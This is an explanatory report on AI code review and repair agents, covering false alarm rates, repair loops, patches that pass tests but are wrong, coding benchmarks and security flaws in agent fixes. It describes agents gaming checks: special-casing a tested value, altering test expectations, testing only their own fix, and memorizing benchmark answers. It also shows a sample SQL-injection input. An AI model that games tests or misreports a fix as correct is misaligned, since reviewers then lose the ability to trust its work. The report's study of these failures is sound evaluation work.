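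Some of these defects may not matter to a team. In 29 programs, the only fault appeared at the limit of the numbers the program can handle. If those programs count as correct, the models rejected 5.0% of correct programs when asked for a verdict and 8.7% when asked to explain and fix. The corrected rates may also be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in rejected programs and may have missed some in accepted ones. Still, a developer who dismisses an odd-looking finding without trying it will sometimes miss a real bug in a case nobody thought to test.

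The choice of model made more difference than the prompt. On the audited labels, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of the supposedly correct programs under the fuller prompt and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. The programs were all short, self-contained functions with a written requirement. Real pull requests are longer and often have vaguer descriptions, so a team can't assume its own rate will be as low as 5.9%.

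### Testing the finding before the fix

On the audited labels, the six models offered 406 fixes for supposedly correct programs, and 17.5% of these failed the tests or did not run. Some of those programs did need fixing. When Farrag excluded the programs that had proved defective, the share rose to 28.9% (35 of 121 fixes), although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The other needless fixes passed their tests, but someone still has to review them, and they may have changed behaviour that no test covers.

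An agent that can run code may still not test its own findings. Farrag also gave some of the programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra and had permission to run Python. It caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 supposedly correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. A successful run showed that the fix worked, but not that the original program was wrong. Teams should therefore explicitly instruct agents to run the original code first, on the input named in the finding.

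Jin and Chen proposed a mechanical check that runs the original program and the fix on the same tests and on newly generated inputs. If both behave identically, or if only the fix fails, the check overturns the rejection of the original program. In Farrag's replication, it overturned 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs. It also wrongly overturned 11 rejections of buggy programs, so it shouldn't dismiss findings by itself.

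The check may be more useful for finding an input on which the two versions differ. In 64 of the comparisons where the outputs differed, the requirement allowed the input, and in 57 of those it supported the fix. With such an input, a developer can answer a concrete question, such as what shipping should cost for a particular order, which is much easier than judging whether an agent's explanation is convincing.

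Asking the same model again is a weaker test. When Farrag's models rechecked supposedly correct programs they had rejected, under the same conditions, only 28 of 167 rejections became acceptances.

### Why rare bugs mean more false alarms

Many of a reviewer's flags can be false alarms even if it flags only 5.9% of correct changes, because correct changes usually far outnumber buggy ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes have a bug. With the explain-and-fix prompt and the corrected labels, Farrag's models detected 99.2% of the buggy programs. At that rate, they would flag 9.9 of the 10 buggy changes. They would also flag 5.9% of the 90 correct changes, or 5.3 of them. Precision would therefore be about 65%, or 9.9 of the 15.2 flagged changes.

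If only one change in 100 has a bug, the same reviewer flags about one buggy change and 5.8 correct ones. Precision falls to about 15%, although the reviewer is as good as before. In general, precision is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of changes with a bug, *d* is the share of those that the reviewer detects, and *f* is the share of correct changes that it flags.

| Buggy changes per 100 | Buggy changes flagged | Correct changes flagged | Precision |
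|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 88% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15% |

A detection rate of 99.2% is unrealistic for pull requests. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in CRBugBench's open-source tasks. At that rate, precision would be 58% if ten in 100 changes were buggy and 11% if one in 100 were. The false alarm rate is probably also higher for pull requests, because the agent has more code to misread in a long diff.

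A team therefore can't rely on the precision a vendor measured on someone else's code. The same agent will produce a larger share of false alarms if the team's developers are careful and its tests catch most bugs before the review. Asking the agent for a verdict without an explanation would raise precision a little, from 65% to about 75% in the case with ten buggy changes. But a bare "no" gives the developer nothing to reproduce, whereas the explanations in Farrag's study nearly always identified the bug when there was one, at least according to the AI models that graded them.

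### When the fixing never stops

Precision also falls with each round of successful repairs because fewer bugs remain. An agent that keeps reviewing and fixing the same code therefore spends a growing share of its effort on correct code, and each needless fix may break it.

In September, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) studied such a loop in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*. They used correct and incorrect C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. In each round, a model received the current program, looked for a bug and edited the code. It had no tests, no record of earlier rounds and no description of what the program was supposed to do. After each round, the researchers checked whether the program was correct, using tests hidden from the model.

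The repair rate, *a*, is the chance that one round turns a wrong program into a correct one, and the damage rate, *b*, is the chance that it turns a correct program into a wrong one. When the model Qwen2.5-7B started from correct programs and made one small edit at a time, *a* was 0.041 and *b* was 0.424, so it was about ten times as likely to break a correct program as to repair a wrong one.

These two rates determine where the loop ends up, provided they stay constant. Let *x* be the share of programs that are correct now. After another round, the correct programs are those that were correct and escaped damage, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

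*x*(next) = *x*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *x*)*a*

The share stops changing when the loop breaks as many programs as it repairs, so that *xb* = (1 − *x*)*a*. Solving for *x* gives *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.041/0.465, or about 9%, with the rates above. The share approaches this value from any starting point. Even if every program is correct at first, the share falls to 58% after one round and to about 13% after five.

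The rates did not stay constant. When the same model started from wrong programs, its repair rate was only 0.004, presumably because these programs were harder to fix. In many runs, the model also eventually found nothing more to change or kept cycling through the same edits. In one program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed a length calculation from *l* − *k* + 1 to *l* − *k*, then changed it back in the next round, giving an explanation each time. It had no record of its earlier edits, so it could not detect the reversal.

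Qwen2.5-7B's damage rate also depended on how it edited the code, falling from 0.424 when it made one small edit to 0.099 when it rewrote the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite makes it easier to keep the logic consistent.

Both models in the study were small and are now old, so the 9% figure does not predict how a current repair agent would perform. Farrag's results allow a rough comparison. The six current models flagged 5.9% of correct programs, and 28.9% of the resulting fixes did harm, which gives a damage rate of about 0.017. They detected 99.2% of the buggy programs, and 93.1% of their fixes to those programs passed the tests, which gives a repair rate of about 0.92. With these rates, the same formula gives a long-run share of correct programs of 98%. That is too optimistic for real projects, where bugs are harder to find and passing the tests does not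 prove a fix correct. But the comparison suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the model and on whether it has information about what the code is supposed to do.

Even a good repair agent needs a limit on the number of rounds and a record of what it has already tried. If an edit restores an earlier version, the agent should stop and a person should look at the code.

### How developers respond to AI comments

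Lin and colleagues collected 31,073 comments that CodeRabbit's agent made in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025, including only comments that a developer had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% led to a discussion among the developers. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point per month, and CodeRabbit has changed its models since then, so the acceptance rate is probably higher now.

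In 42% of the rejections, however, the developers considered the point valid but didn't want the change. One developer declined a suggestion to handle errors because the code was only a prototype. About 15% of the rejected comments repeated a known point or concerned something outside the pull request. Only 43.3% of the rejections were false alarms in the strict sense, or about 24% of all the comments with a reply. Just over two fifths of these false alarms occurred because the agent had misread the lines it was commenting on, and a similar share because it didn't understand how the wider system worked.

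The sorting method may make the rejection rate look too high. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies, with instructions to count each one as a rejection unless the developer clearly accepted the comment or brought in a colleague. A reply that only asked the agent a question could therefore count as a rejection. CodeRabbit also posted more than ten times as many comments as the study covers, and most of them received no reply. Some developers may have fixed the code without replying, and others may have ignored the comment.

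Cynthia and colleagues used a different measure to study 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked it so on GitHub. That was true of 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These rates are not comparable with CodeRabbit's 36.4%, because they include comments without a reply and because anyone on the project can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code.

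Unresolved comments are also an unreliable sign that the agent was wrong. The researchers read 470 discussions under such comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the suggestion but never marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer had chosen the existing design on purpose. The agent was simply wrong in 67. Developers can be wrong too, and these figures don't measure how often they dismissed a report of a real bug.

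Developers may also accept some comments because they are easy to apply. They resolved or acted on 75.5% of the comments that came with a ready-made code change, compared with 64.6% of the others, though the comments with a code change may have been better. A team that measures its review agent by acceptance alone could reward it for needless fixes that take one click to apply.

Records of the sorting itself would be more informative. If developers label each finding "reproduced", "false alarm", "intended" or "out of scope", the team can estimate precision for its own code after a few weeks. Many "intended" labels call for better instructions about the project, while many false alarms may call for a better model.

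### Can AI sort the findings?

A team with hundreds of findings a week will be tempted to let another agent throw out the bad ones. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well this works. It contains 1,199 review comments from popular Python projects, of which 764 are technically correct and 435 are not. An agent receives a comment, the pull request and a copy of the repository, and decides whether the comment's claims are true.

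The models missed most of the 130 incorrect comments set aside for testing. GLM-5.3 flagged 20.8% of them, Claude Opus 5 11.5% and GPT-5.5 9.2%. Sentinel, a smaller model that the researchers had trained for this task, flagged 37.7%. Opus 5 labelled 95% of all the test comments trustworthy, although only 64% were.

The test is somewhat artificial. The researchers made 370 of the 435 incorrect comments by altering correct ones written by human reviewers, for example by inserting a "not", swapping a function name or attaching the comment to the wrong place in the code. Review agents' own mistakes, such as inventing a requirement, may be easier or harder to spot.

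Even so, the result fits the study of false accusations, in which models also tended to go along with a claim that something was wrong. If a team asks a second agent to check a finding, the agent's approval is therefore weak evidence that the finding is valid. Its rejection is more informative, because Opus 5 was right 83% of the time when it called a comment wrong. That figure would be lower in a project where fewer of the comments are wrong.

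Lin and colleagues instead trained small models on earlier comments and developers' replies to predict which comments developers would reject. The best model identified 87% of the rejected comments, but developers had accepted or discussed about a third of the comments it flagged. Used as an automatic filter, it would hide many useful findings. It would also learn any bad habits the developers have, such as dismissing warnings about missing error handling. Using such a model to decide which comments appear first would be safer. A second agent can help more by trying to write a test that makes the program fail as described, since a developer can run the test without trusting either agent.

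## Judging a bug fix that passes its tests

Once a developer has a test that reproduces a bug, a repair agent can keep editing the code until that test passes. The result is called a plausible patch. It is correct only if it gives the intended behaviour in all cases, including those no test covers. Since a wrong patch can produce the same test results as a correct one, someone has to read the change. An AI review only partly replaces that reading, because review agents find fewer bugs in fixes than in new features.

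### A special case that passes every test

Suppose the online shop also sells in euros, and orders ship free from $50 or from €45. The function that works out the shipping fee, with all amounts in cents, contains the bug from the customer's complaint:

```python
FREE_FROM = {"USD": 5000, "EUR": 4500}

def shipping(total, currency):
    if total > FREE_FROM[currency]:
        return 0
    return 600
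```

For an order of exactly $50 the function should return 0, but it returns 600, or $6. A developer adds a test for that order, and the test fails. The repair agent then submits this patch:

```diff
 def shipping(total, currency):
+    if total == 5000 and currency == "USD":
+        return 0
     if total > FREE_FROM[currency]:
         return 0
```

The new test passes, and so do the old ones, which cover orders of $40, $60 and €60. But the fault is in the comparison, which the agent left alone. The correct patch adds a single character:

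```diff
 def shipping(total, currency):
-    if total > FREE_FROM[currency]:
+    if total >= FREE_FROM[currency]:
         return 0
```

| Order | Tested? | Original code | Special case | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | yes | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| $50 | yes | $6 (wrong) | free | free |
| $60 | yes | free | free | free |
| €60 | yes | free | free | free |
| €45 | no | €6 (wrong) | €6 (wrong) | free |

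The special case will also cause errors in dollar orders if the shop changes its limit. If the limit drops to $40, for example, customers with orders of exactly $40 will pay for shipping, and whoever investigates will have to work out why the code mentions $50.

Tests check only a sample of what a program does. This small function has 200,000 possible inputs, counting totals up to 1,000 in each currency, and the shop tests four of them. With the special case in place, only one input gives a wrong fee, so 1,000 more tests on random inputs would have a 0.5% chance of finding it. Customers will find it sooner, because people add things to their basket to reach the free shipping limit.

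*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a real patch of this kind. In a Java charting library, copying an empty time series caused an error because the code tried to copy the items from position 0 to −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a special case for empty series, and every test passed. The library's developers had instead rewritten the method to duplicate the whole object along with its data, which the model's version did not do.

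### Trying again until the tests pass

Letting an agent make more attempts produces more passing patches but doesn't make a passing patch more trustworthy. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests, and an 85% chance of failing them. After one attempt at each of 100 bugs, about 15 patches pass, and five of those are wrong. If the agent can retry each bug until a patch passes, up to 20 attempts, about 96 patches pass, and 32 of those are wrong.

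If each attempt has a chance *c* of being correct and a chance *w* of being wrong but passing, the share of passing patches that are wrong is *w*/(*c* + *w*), however many attempts the agent makes. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but a real agent reads the error messages between attempts. It may use them to find the cause of the bug, or may just learn which value the test expects.

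*BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts plausible and correct patches separately. The researchers ran two repair systems, RepairAgent and ReinFix, on 835 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real faults in 17 Java projects. When a passing patch differed from the developers' own, the researchers judged by hand whether it gave the intended behaviour. The table shows the results with GPT-6 Luna.

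| Repair system | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Wrong share of plausible patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 74 | 59 | 20% |
| RepairAgent with a checked plan | 336 | 256 | 24% |
| ReinFix | 293 | 203 | 31% |
| ReinFix with a checked plan | 407 | 327 | 20% |

The researchers added the checked plan themselves. Before editing, the model writes down what the code should do, how it fails to do that, and where the fix belongs. In a second call, the same model compares the plan with the documentation, the failing tests and the code, and sends it back if anything is missing or unsupported. The plan greatly increased the number of correct fixes, and with RepairAgent it cut the average cost per bug from 14 cents to 6. It did not consistently make patches that passed the tests more likely to be correct, and at least a fifth of them were wrong with or without the plan.

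Documentation, here mostly the comments above a function, had more effect on the share of plausible patches that were wrong. In the RepairAgent version with a plan, that share rose from 24% to 34% when Su and colleagues removed the documentation. A likely reason is that a comment can state the general rule, while a failing test gives one example of it. A team that wants better fixes could therefore start by adding the comment "free from the limit upwards, in every currency" above the shipping function.

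The bugs in Defects4J are old and public, so the model may have seen some of the fixes in training. Su and colleagues also used 41 newer Java bugs, created after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2, the other model they tested. With a plan, ReinFix produced 21 plausible patches for these bugs. Five of them (24%) were wrong, though this is a very small sample.

### What a wrong fix looks like

Cai and colleagues examined 812 repairs by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and judged 590 of them wrong. All three models date from 2025, and each had one try, saw only the faulty functions and some tests, and could not run any code. The failure rate therefore means little for a current agent. The types of mistake are more useful, because a reader can look for each in a diff.

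| Kind of wrong fix | Sign to look for | Cases found by Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a symptom or another part of the code instead of the cause | The edit hides an error where it appears, for example by skipping a missing value | 271 |
| Edits the right place in the wrong way | The changed lines don't restore the rule that the bug broke | 109 |
| Repairs only some of the affected places | A search finds the same mistake in code outside the diff | 52 |
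| Adds a special case for the test | A value from the bug report or the test appears in a new condition | 12 |
| Makes unrelated or unnecessary edits | Extra conditions, renamed variables, tidied files | 14, extra conditions only |
| Changes or deletes tests | Missing checks, new expected values, skipped tests | impossible in this study |
| Breaks something elsewhere | Code outside the diff uses the edited function | no separate count |

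Of the other 132 wrong repairs, 90 did not compile, 20 had a wrong limit or condition, 15 misused a function from the project or a library, and seven fit no category. An agent that can build the program would notice most of the 90 compile failures itself. Of the 500 wrong repairs that did compile, more than half missed the cause of the bug.

Most of the wrong repairs failed a test, so a team would never have merged them, but about 16% of them, roughly 97, passed every test. Since 222 correct repairs also passed, about 30% of all passing repairs were wrong, close to what Su and colleagues found for ReinFix without a plan. Only 12 of the 97 were special cases for the test, so a reviewer who looks only for suspicious constants, like the 5000 in the shop's patch, would miss the great majority.

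Fixes that treat only the symptom are harder to spot because they often look like careful programming. Suppose the shop's checkout crashes when a product has no price. An agent can stop the crash by treating a missing price as zero, and the test that reproduced the crash will pass. Customers then get the product for free, and the fault that deleted the price remains.

Bugs that need changes in several places were much harder for the systems Su and colleagues tested. With GPT-6 Luna, ReinFix and a plan, the correct-fix rate was 62% when the developers' patch had changed one block of code, but about 10% when it had changed several. Cai and colleagues describe a wrong repair in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected only one of the two code paths that handled missing values.

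An agent that can edit the tests has an even easier way to pass them. In the shop, it could change the expected fee for a $50 order from zero to $6, and the whole suite would pass with the bug still there. Some correct fixes do require changing a test. If an older test expected a $6 fee at exactly $50, the correct patch would make that test fail. A pull request that changes the test should explain why the old expectation was wrong.

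### Would a maintainer accept it?

From 2024 until early 2026, the usual measure of a repair agent was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that decide its score. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair, and the rest check that everything else still works.

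For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI patches. Maintainers decide what joins a project's main code. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

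Some of those patches did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted hardly more often than those of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality.

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so "about half" does not describe current agents. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after the first review. METR expects better instructions and feedback would remove many of the objections.

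Tests can also reject a correct patch, which is one reason OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

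OpenAI's second reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the fix when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes when given hints. Rising scores could therefore reflect memorization as well as skill.

The audit and METR's review examined different samples, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. METR's maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. Some of these patches came from older models that made more real mistakes, whereas OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are more likely.

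OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation later in the year. About 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes part of the problem to how developers write tests. The tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that works equally well. The same can happen in a team's own project, where a failing test may mean that the fix is wrong or that the test accepts only one way of writing it.

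Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to try to measure directly whether a patch would be accepted. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, at over 40 hours per task, and also wrote the marking rules. A patch scores zero if it breaks a mandatory rule, and otherwise earns points for quality.

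One of the tasks required a new helper function to print every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 printed only the first line with the helper and sent the rest straight to the same output. Users would see no difference, so tests of behaviour miss the mistake. But if someone later changes where the helper prints, most of each long warning will still go to the old place, so the patch fails the maintainer's rules.

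Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the second version of the benchmark, has larger tasks and more mandatory rules. Many of these rules concern thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code that the task description doesn't mention. When the new version appeared in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison.

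A patch can meet every mandatory rule and still lose points for style, so these scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The share that passes is at least as high as the score. FrontierCode includes new features and performance work as well as bug fixes. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes them harder for models to memorise but also harder for outsiders to check. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, the research group Epoch AI still files the previous version under "Not enough info".

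Teams choosing a repair agent may learn more from the gaps between models than from the top score. Two agents that seem close on well-described tasks can be far apart when they have to work out for themselves what else needs fixing. On version 1.1, Opus 5.5 led the open model Kimi K3 by about 10 percentage points, 54.6% to 44.2%. On version 2.0, Kimi K3 fell to 17.7%, and the gap was almost 28 points.

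Human fixes are an imperfect standard too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found rare cases that the merged code handled badly. Cai et al. and Su et al. both relied on the developers' patch to determine the intended behaviour, so they may have misjudged a few repairs.

### Wrong code or unwanted work

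A rejected pull request doesn't always contain a mistake. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the discussions, test results and later edits of 353 rejected pull requests by agents from the AIDev collection, which ends in August 2025. In 35.7% they found clear signs that the code was at fault, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons: someone had already fixed the problem, a newer pull request had replaced the old one, discussion had stopped, or the pull request had only been a trial.

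The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection, often because someone had closed the pull request without a comment. The share of faulty pull requests could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of these contained bad code, to about 69%, if all of them did. A rejection rate is not enough to place an agent within that range.

It can also be a poor basis for comparing agents. Bad code accounted for 47.8% of the rejections for OpenAI Codex but only 24.2% for Devin, whose pull requests were more often rejected for workflow reasons. Peralta and colleagues suggest that the projects using each agent had different practices, such as stricter automatic checks or more rounds of review.

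Acceptance doesn't prove that a fix is good, either. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested or made changes. Some of these were surely good at the first attempt, but the records don't show how many bugs they contained. In 15.4%, a reviewer had asked for revisions or edited the code, often to add missing tests or follow the project's conventions. A team that labels its review findings can also label the pull requests it closes, separating "wrong code" from "no longer needed".

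### Reading a fix in order

Reviewers can check the cause first, because there is no point reading further if the fix addresses the wrong one. The agent's description should explain in a sentence or two why the original code failed. A good explanation also predicts other failures that the reviewer can test. If the shop's agent writes that the comparison leaves out orders exactly at the limit, then an order of €45, the limit in euros, should fail in the old code and work in the new. With the special case in place, it still fails. An explanation that only repeats the complaint, such as "orders of $50 were charged for shipping", gives the reviewer nothing to try beyond the existing test.

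The reader next checks the patch's scope. Every changed line should help fix the stated cause of the bug, and anything else belongs in a separate pull request. FrontierCode checks this automatically with limits on the files and the number of lines a patch may touch, and a team can set similar limits for routine fixes. The reader should also look for missing changes, such as a correction to the old rule in the shop's confirmation e-mail.

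The reviewer should then read the changes to the tests, beginning with removed checks and altered expectations. Any new test should fail on the old code, as FrontierCode requires of the tests that agents write. Checking this takes one extra run, and without it a reviewer can mistake a useless test for evidence that the fix works. In one Java project, the bug appeared only when a program compared an object with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead wrote a test with missing objects, which the old code already handled correctly.

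A test that fails on the old code can still be wrong. Among 185 faulty tests that Cai and colleagues classified, nine failed on the old code and passed on the model's own patch, but failed on the developers' fix. In each case, the model had put the same misunderstanding into the patch and the test. A test written by someone who has not seen the patch is less likely to repeat that misunderstanding.

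The last check is of the other code that calls the edited function, where even a correct patch can cause a regression. Suppose the shop's refund page calls `shipping` to work out how much a customer originally paid. A customer who returns a $50 order from last week paid $6 for shipping, but the corrected function returns zero, so the refund is $6 short. The refund page should read the fee from the stored order instead, and the team has to make that change before it releases the fix.

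## Checking fixes for security flaws

An ordinary bug fix can work for every customer and still introduce a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, and a security patch can fail to remove one. Developers usually test fixes with the inputs that honest people will use, and few test suites contain malicious input, so security needs its own check.

### A better search that leaks every order

Suppose customers of the online shop can search their past orders, but the search finds only exact product names. Someone who types "lamp" doesn't find her "desk lamp". The function sends the database a query in SQL, the language that most databases use:

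```python
def find_orders(db, customer_id, text):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND product = ?",
        (customer_id, text))
```

The question marks are placeholders. The database receives the command and the values separately, so it treats whatever the customer types as text to look for. A repair agent then submits this patch:

```diff
 def find_orders(db, customer_id, text):
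     return db.execute(
-        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND product = ?",
-        (customer_id, text))
+        f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = {customer_id}"
+        f" AND product LIKE '%{text}%'")
```

A search for "lamp" now finds the desk lamp, and the tests pass. But the new code pastes the customer's text into the command. If someone types `' OR 1=1 --`, the apostrophe ends the search text early, `OR 1=1` adds a condition that is always true, and the two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line. The database returns every order in the shop. Programmers call this SQL injection. An honest customer might notice only that a search for "children's lamp" causes an error, because of the apostrophe. A safe patch would keep both placeholders, write `product LIKE ?`, and add the percent signs to the value.

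The agent OpenHands made a similar mistake in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) found it while examining patches for SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. Django was producing invalid SQL when a validation rule contained a sort order, and its developers fixed this by removing the sort order before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder and wrote its own SQL, using placeholders for the values but inserting the column names straight into the command. An attack would require a website that lets users influence those names. Sajadi and colleagues assumed this condition but did not demonstrate it.

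### How often ordinary fixes add a vulnerability

Sajadi and colleagues checked the files from before and after each patch with three security scanners, which search code for known dangerous patterns without running it. They kept a new alert only if at least two scanners had flagged the same file, and one researcher then inspected each remaining alert. The table covers the 2,294 problems in the SWE-bench test set.

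| Source of the patches | Alerts inspected | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Problems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 195 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, without an agent | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Human developers | 3 | 2 | 2 |

OpenHands added 44 vulnerabilities, far more than the other agents, but 35 of them came from three problems. Its diff for one of those problems was more than 500,000 lines long. Of the alerts that the researchers discarded, 75 were in packages or tools that the agent had left in the repository, and 35 were in scripts it had written to reproduce the bug. OpenHands added at least one vulnerability in about 0.5% of problems, compared with about 0.1% for the developers. The other agents' counts are too small to distinguish them from the developers.

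These results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenHands and AutoCodeRover used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and SWE-agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The older models' errors are still worth knowing about, though. Sajadi and colleagues also had Llama 3.3, working without an agent, write patches for about 21,000 problems, and confirmed 135 new vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' patches. Asked to strengthen one project's password storage, the model wrote its own version with SHA-256, a fast function that makes stolen passwords easier to guess, instead of upgrading the slower and safer method the project already had.

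Llama's vulnerable patches changed an average of 1.72 files, compared with 1.25 across all its patches, but they didn't change more lines. The agents' vulnerable patches also tended to change more files. A fix that changes files with no clear link to the bug's stated cause therefore deserves a closer security check, even if the fix is short.

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) later found much less cause for alarm. It examined 4,762 agent-written pull requests that popular Python projects had accepted or rejected without comment or discussion. In 98.5% of them, the number of vulnerabilities that the scanner Semgrep detected in the project stayed the same. OpenAI's Codex had submitted 4,557 of the pull requests, so the figure is weak evidence about other agents. The pull requests come from AIDev and are more than a year old.

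### What a scanner's count leaves out

The 98.5% is a net figure, so a pull request that removes one vulnerability and adds another leaves the count unchanged. This happened in at least some form with Cursor, where 9.8% of accepted pull requests introduced a certain type of weakness and 9.8% removed the same type. Hasan and colleagues call the match a coincidence. The agent may instead have moved or rewritten lines that the scanner had already flagged, so that one alert disappeared and another took its place.

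A pull request can also be unsafe when the count is unchanged, because many changes touch nothing that the scanner has a rule for. Suppose the shop's repair agent had kept the placeholders but dropped the condition `customer_id = ?`. Every customer could then search everyone's orders, but the query would still be well formed, and there is no general pattern a scanner could use to detect that orders are private. Review agents often miss such logic errors too.

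Alerts can also overstate the danger. Inspection confirmed fewer than a quarter of the 195 OpenHands alerts, even though two scanners had both flagged the file. A scanner can usefully point a reader to particular lines, but comparing two agents by their raw alert counts could mostly show which one leaves more scripts behind.

Researchers can also start from known vulnerabilities and look for the code that caused them. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026) lists 78 vulnerabilities, published between May 2025 and late March 2026, that it traces to AI-written code. It rates 43 of them critical or high in severity. The list includes vulnerabilities introduced by new features as well as by fixes. It is probably far from complete, because only 24% of the 46,831 advisories searched had a fix that could be used to trace the fault.

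### Security work by agents in public projects

Agents also submit pull requests meant to improve security, and these often trigger new scanner alerts. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) covers 675 such pull requests from AIDev. Semgrep reported at least one new problem in 104 of them, or 15.4%. That is far more than the 1.5% of silent pull requests whose alert count changed, but the study counted every new alert, even if the same pull request had removed others, and security changes tend to touch riskier code.

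More than a third of the 853 alerts concerned inefficient regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. With some patterns, a carefully chosen input can keep a server busy for so long that it stops answering other users. An agent can easily introduce such a pattern while adding a check on user input meant to improve security. Another 13% of the alerts concerned operating system commands that an attacker might be able to alter, and 10% concerned file paths that could lead outside the intended folder.

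Projects merged 52.4% of the 675 pull requests, including many with alerts. They rejected the one with the most alerts, 109. But as with agents' other pull requests, many rejections had causes unrelated to alerts, such as inactivity or missing tests.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition and found 1,293 security-related pull requests in the same collection, about 4% of those searched. Most of this work was general hardening, such as tests, documentation, safer settings and better error handling. Maintainers merged the security-related pull requests less often than others and took longer over them. Siddiq and colleagues read this as a sign of greater scrutiny, which is plausible, but a pull request can also wait because nobody on the project feels qualified to judge it. Long descriptions and complex changes predicted rejection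 better than security terms did.

By 2026, agents were also helping to fix vulnerabilities serious enough for a public warning. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) searched the code changes cited in GitHub's security advisories for signs of an agent, such as a credit in the commit message. It found 469 advisories with such signs: two from 2024, 36 from 2025 and 431 from the first nine months of 2026. From July to September, these made up 6.4% to 9.9% of each month's advisories. Just over half concerned vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, about the same share as for other advisories.

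The true number could be higher, because projects often lose an agent's credit when they combine several edits into one, or lower, because the cited change is sometimes a test or a release note rather than the fix. The researchers removed 29 advisories because the "Devin" in the credits was a person. The study measures how often agents take part in security fixes, not whether those fixes worked.

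### Blocking one attack without closing the hole

Someone has to attack a fix to find out whether it worked. Suppose the shop merged the faulty search, and a customer reports that typing `' OR 1=1 --` lists everyone's orders. A repair agent could add a line that rejects any search containing `1=1`. The reported attack would fail and the tests would pass, but `' OR 2>1 --` would still list every order.

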